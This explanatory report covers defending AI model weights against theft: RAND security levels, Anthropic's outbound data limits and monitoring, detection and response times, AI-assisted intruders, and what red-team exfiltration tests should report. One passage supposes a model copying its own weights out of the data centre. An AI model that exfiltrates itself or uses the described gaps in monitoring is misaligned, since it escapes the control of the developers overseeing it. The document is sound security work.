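RAND does not set a target for the detection rate or the time to detect at any level. A developer could install everything on the list without knowing whether its staff would notice a theft in time. Level 4 comes closest to a detection test: software inside the protected system continually tries to copy itself and contact an outside computer, and a team also tries to get information out by hand. These exercises are meant to find open routes, but they would also measure detection if someone recorded whether analysts noticed each attempt, as the Interior Department's inspectors did in their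 exfiltration tests.

Level 5 also reverses the military priority by putting security ahead of keeping the service running. Even during an outage, staff must not break the security rules, for example by connecting an outside device to repair a critical fault. A command in the middle of a war could hardly accept that rule, but it makes sense for a developer whose worst outcome is a stolen copy rather than an interrupted service.

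In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on level 5, estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing level 2 and moving firmly into level 3, while a few very advanced ones might have begun on level 4 and some were well behind. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate, because developers do not publish their levels.

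Output limits protect only large assets. A one-megabyte file of code or notes takes eight seconds to send at 1 megabit per second, and only two and a half hours at 400 kilobytes an hour. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which can also leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. To protect such secrets, defenders have to stop the intruder during the access stage, and the paper mainly emphasizes limiting how much any one person knows or any one system holds.

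### Anthropic's outbound limits and outside tests

The AI developer Anthropic has described a defence that relies on how long copying takes. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains the security measures the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's own safety levels, which are separate from RAND's.

The measures included "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. If a theft shows up as unusual bandwidth use, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an intruder who had compromised much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. It did not disclose the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying the weights would take.

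In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic wrote that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which improved detection and response. Anthropic might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Employees need a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to get temporary access to the weights. This leaves defenders fewer legitimate accesses to check and makes an intruder with one stolen account less likely to reach the weights.

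Anthropic also uses honeypots, automatic alerts and outside specialists who simulate attacks. Its security standard called for regular, independent tests by well-known red-teamers. But the report contains no detection rate, time to detect or number of simulated thefts that staff stopped.

The standard covers criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. An outbound limit might still slow these attackers because it works the same way however they got in, but the most capable are the most likely to find a way round it.

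Outsiders have questioned whether the company met even this standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disagrees with the company about which attackers and insiders the standard covers. Published results from an independent test would help settle such a dispute.

The standard came from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, requires regular risk reports, with provisions for external review. A developer could publish detection results in such a report without revealing the details of its sensors.

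Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that a classifier, an automatic filter, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier. The same could happen to an alarm on outbound traffic, although a filter is not a network sensor. Eleven months is more than three times as long as it would take to copy one terabyte at 1 megabit per second, and a single test each year would not rule out a gap of that length.

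### Intruders that use AI

AI could shorten the time an intruder needs to reach the weights. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that in the SolarWinds attack, a person manually controlled each of the intrusions into more than 200 organisations. An attacker who could give this work to AI would need fewer skilled operators and could work on many networks at once.

In May 2025, Thiergart cited a recent case of someone using OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, offensive cyber ability was the biggest cause of changes to Anthropic's risk assessment, including its appendix on weight security. Neither source measures how long an AI-run intrusion takes against live defenders.

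The table shows the calculated effect of greater speed on the chance of stopping the theft, assuming a mean time to detect of 23 days at every stage and a one-hour response.

| Time to reach the weights | 22-hour copy | 93-day copy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 48% | 99% |
| 1 day | 8% | 98% |

Faster intruders greatly weaken a defence that relies on detecting them while they gain access, but hardly affect one that relies on slow data transfer. AI cannot push more data through a connection of fixed capacity, though it could help an intruder remove the limit, find another route or make do with a smaller copy.

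If defenders notice individual actions, an AI that takes 40 actions in an hour gives them as many chances to detect it as one that takes the same 40 actions over a week. But they have less time to respond, so an automatic block on outbound traffic becomes more important.

Tests on a practice network with no live defenders can measure how long an AI takes to reach the weights, but not the detection rate or the response delay. They may also understate that time, because the AI has no reason to be careful. To measure detection and response, testers would need analysts on duty who do not know when the attack will come.

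A model could also steal its own weights. Thiergart argued that developers should treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider threat and contain them well enough that a model cannot immediately copy itself out. A model running in the data centre is already close to its weights, so its access stage could be very short. That would leave the outbound limit and the response to it as the main defence.

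### When late detection still helps

A thief who has copied encrypted weights cannot use them without the key. If defenders notice the theft before the thief obtains the key, they can encrypt their own copy of the weights with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key. Changing the key alone would not protect the stolen copy, because the old key still decrypts it.

This works only if the old key is still safe. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder on that computer may be able to take them unencrypted. At level 4, RAND recommends "confidential computing", in which a protected part of the hardware creates the key and never releases it. The versions for AI chips were still new in 2024 and did not protect against physical attacks.

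Stolen models also lose commercial value as better ones appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power, so stealing it would save much less than when it was new.

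Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that theft might still give an attacker years of advantage, and that his main concern was misuse. If someone can use a model to do something terrible, they can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

Late detection can also show who took the weights. Governments could then prosecute or impose sanctions, and that prospect might deter other thieves. But the evidence has to survive until the theft is detected. The agency in CISA's five-month test kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the end of a 93-day copy, those logs would no longer cover the beginning.

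The strongest reason to look for old intrusions is that the intruder may still have access. Someone with 14 months of access could steal several models in turn, but defenders who discover the first theft can still protect the next model.

### What a developer's test should report

A red team can copy a file of random numbers instead of real weights, provided the file is just as large and stored behind the same controls. The inspectors general similarly used invented personal records. The team should try the fastest transfer that the limits allow and several slower ones, because nobody knows how the chance of detection changes with speed. It should also try again after an automatic block, to see whether anyone has followed up.

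| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Copies stopped in time | How many attempts the red team made, and how many the defenders stopped before the whole file, and before a tenth of it, had left |
| Time to reach the weights | Time from first access until the red team could read the file, and any access it received at the start |
| Copying time | File size, speed and total across all routes and accounts |
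| Time to detect | When a person recognised the intrusion, whether copying had begun, and how many attempts nobody noticed |
| Response delay | Time from recognition until data stopped leaving by every route |
| Automatic blocks | Which transfers software stopped, whether anyone followed up, and whether a second attempt worked |
| Data lost | How much left before the transfer stopped, and whether the red team could have decrypted it |
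| Conditions | The red team's skill and use of AI, what the defenders knew in advance, and which attacks were off-limits |

Even ten stops in ten independent attempts would show, with 95% confidence, only that the defenders stop at least 74% of copies.
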